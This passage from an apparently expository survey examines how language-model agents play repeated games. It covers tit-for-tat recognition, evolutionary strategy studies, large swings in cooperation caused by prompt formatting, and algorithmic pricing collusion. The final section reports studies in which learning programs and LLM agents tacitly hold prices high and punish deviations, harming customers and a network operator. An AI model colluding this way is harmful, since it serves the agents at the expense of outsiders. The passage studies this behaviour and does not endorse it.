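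The mistake perpetuates itself. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like a player who always defects. The model then treated it as one and kept defecting. A player can recognize tit-for-tat only by varying its own moves, which limits the clarity that Axelrod counted among the rule's strengths. One cooperative move would distinguish the two strategies but lower the model's payoff by 1 in that round. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, cooperation resumes and adds 2 to the model's payoff in every later round. At δ = 0.9, the test is worth making if the chance that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat is above about 6 percent.

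Other researchers ask a model to write a complete strategy in advance, so that its play doesn't waver from move to move. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, turned these into programs and let them play matches of 1,000 rounds. The payoffs then determined which attitudes spread through a simulated population of twelve agents, until only one attitude remained. The study tested each model with three kinds of prompt, making twelve combinations.

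When the population started with equal numbers of each attitude, cooperation was the most frequent final state in ten of the twelve combinations, and neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two. Aggressive agents took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs, less than the 33 percent expected by chance. With 10 percent of moves altered at random, they took over more often in all twelve combinations, in 14 to 40 percent of runs.

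This advantage for cooperation arises partly because the models' aggressive strategies were poor. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. When Zúñiga Bolívar had each model criticise and rewrite its strategies, the aggressive ones gained ground on the cooperative ones in all four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of runs that ended in aggression rose from 2 to 23 percent, and from 12 to 59 percent when eight of the twelve agents were aggressive at the start.

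Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran ten-round games in English and Vietnamese with older models, including GPT-4o. As expected when the last round is known, the agents moved towards defection near the end. The language of the prompt sometimes changed their behaviour as much as the choice of model did.

### How far the wording moves the results

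A threshold for δ applies to a fixed strategy, but a language model's strategy can change with details of the prompt that game theorists wouldn't count as part of the game. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by describing the same player, a strategist who wants to maximise its payoff, in different formats. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 percent of moves when the description was a paragraph of prose, but in only 23.0 percent when it was a bulleted list.

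Ye and colleagues also varied how they presented the game (in neutral, moral or risk-related language) and how they laid out the history of past rounds. The table gives the largest resulting difference in cooperation between two versions, in percentage points:

| Model | Format of the player's description | Presentation of the game | Layout of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
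| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

The differences in the first column are all larger than chance would explain, but the two larger figures for Gemini in the other columns are not. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), by the same group, reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which the gap for GPT-5.2 was 76 points and moral language raised cooperation most consistently. The two papers share a test bed, so they count as one audit.

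Repeated play magnified the effect. Switching from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by about 27 points on average against fixed opponents such as tit-for-tat and a random player. When two copies of the model played each other, the change was 75 points, because each copy also reacted to the other's changed behaviour. Claude Haiku and Gemini showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek's cooperation changed less between two copies than against fixed opponents.

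These shifts are large compared with most of the effects researchers have tried to measure. A designer cannot rely on a finding that a model is cooperative, or that it plays something like tit-for-tat, until it has been shown to hold when the prompt is reworded. The finding about messages comes from one small model and one set of prompts, and nobody has tested it this way. In a network protocol, it is safer to have ordinary code apply the matching rule and the punishments, and to give the language model only decisions that the equilibrium does not depend on.

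### When cooperation harms outsiders

Restraint among players usually benefits everybody who uses a radio channel, but restraint among sellers harms their customers. Lu and Wright had already shown that price-matching firms can use tit-for-tat to hold prices above the competitive level, and learning programs can find such arrangements by themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. When the researchers made one program cut its price, its rival responded with cuts of its own, although nobody had programmed it to punish, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

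Yao and colleagues' second experiment shows the mechanism with language models. Two agents each choose a quantity x, and with X as the total each earns x(15 − X). Yao and colleagues describe the agents as buyers who drive up the price, but the formula fits two sellers equally well. With no production costs, their market price is 15 − X:

| | Quantity of each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
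| Nash equilibrium | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Both hold back | 3.75 | 7.5 | 28.1 |
| One holds back, the other plays its best reply | 3.75 and 5.625 | 5.6 | 21.1 and 31.6 |

The two agents each started with a quantity of 5. One reduced its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed a round later, and by round 5 both were at 3.75. The experimenters then forced one of them up to 5.625. The other retaliated by raising its quantity to 5, slightly above its best reply, and returned to 3.75 after the experimenters had made the offender drop to 2.5. In round 9 of a ten-round game, an agent raised its quantity to 4.5, and a pure best reply of 5.25 followed in the last round.

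When sellers hold back in this way, their profits rise by about 6 in total and their customers lose about 22. The threat that sustains this is no harsher than in the networks. If the other firm returns to the Nash quantity forever after a deviation, a δ of 0.53 is enough. The bidding game also harms an outsider, the network operator. The capacity is worth 2 in total however the two agents divide it, so their low bids create no value and cut the operator's income from 1 to 0.2. The outcome is "efficient" only if we count the bidders' payoffs alone.

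It is less clear whether language models that set prices would do this without a hint. Yao and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) as evidence that such agents can reach prices above the competitive level. They also cite experiments in which agents played so inconsistently that their moves looked random. In their own bidding game, the prompt supplied both the idea of mutual restraint and the punishment.

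Hiding individual moves would make such collusion harder when there are more than two sellers, as it did among the bidders. But prices would be difficult to hide in a shop or on a website, because customers need to see them and a rival's program can read the same page.
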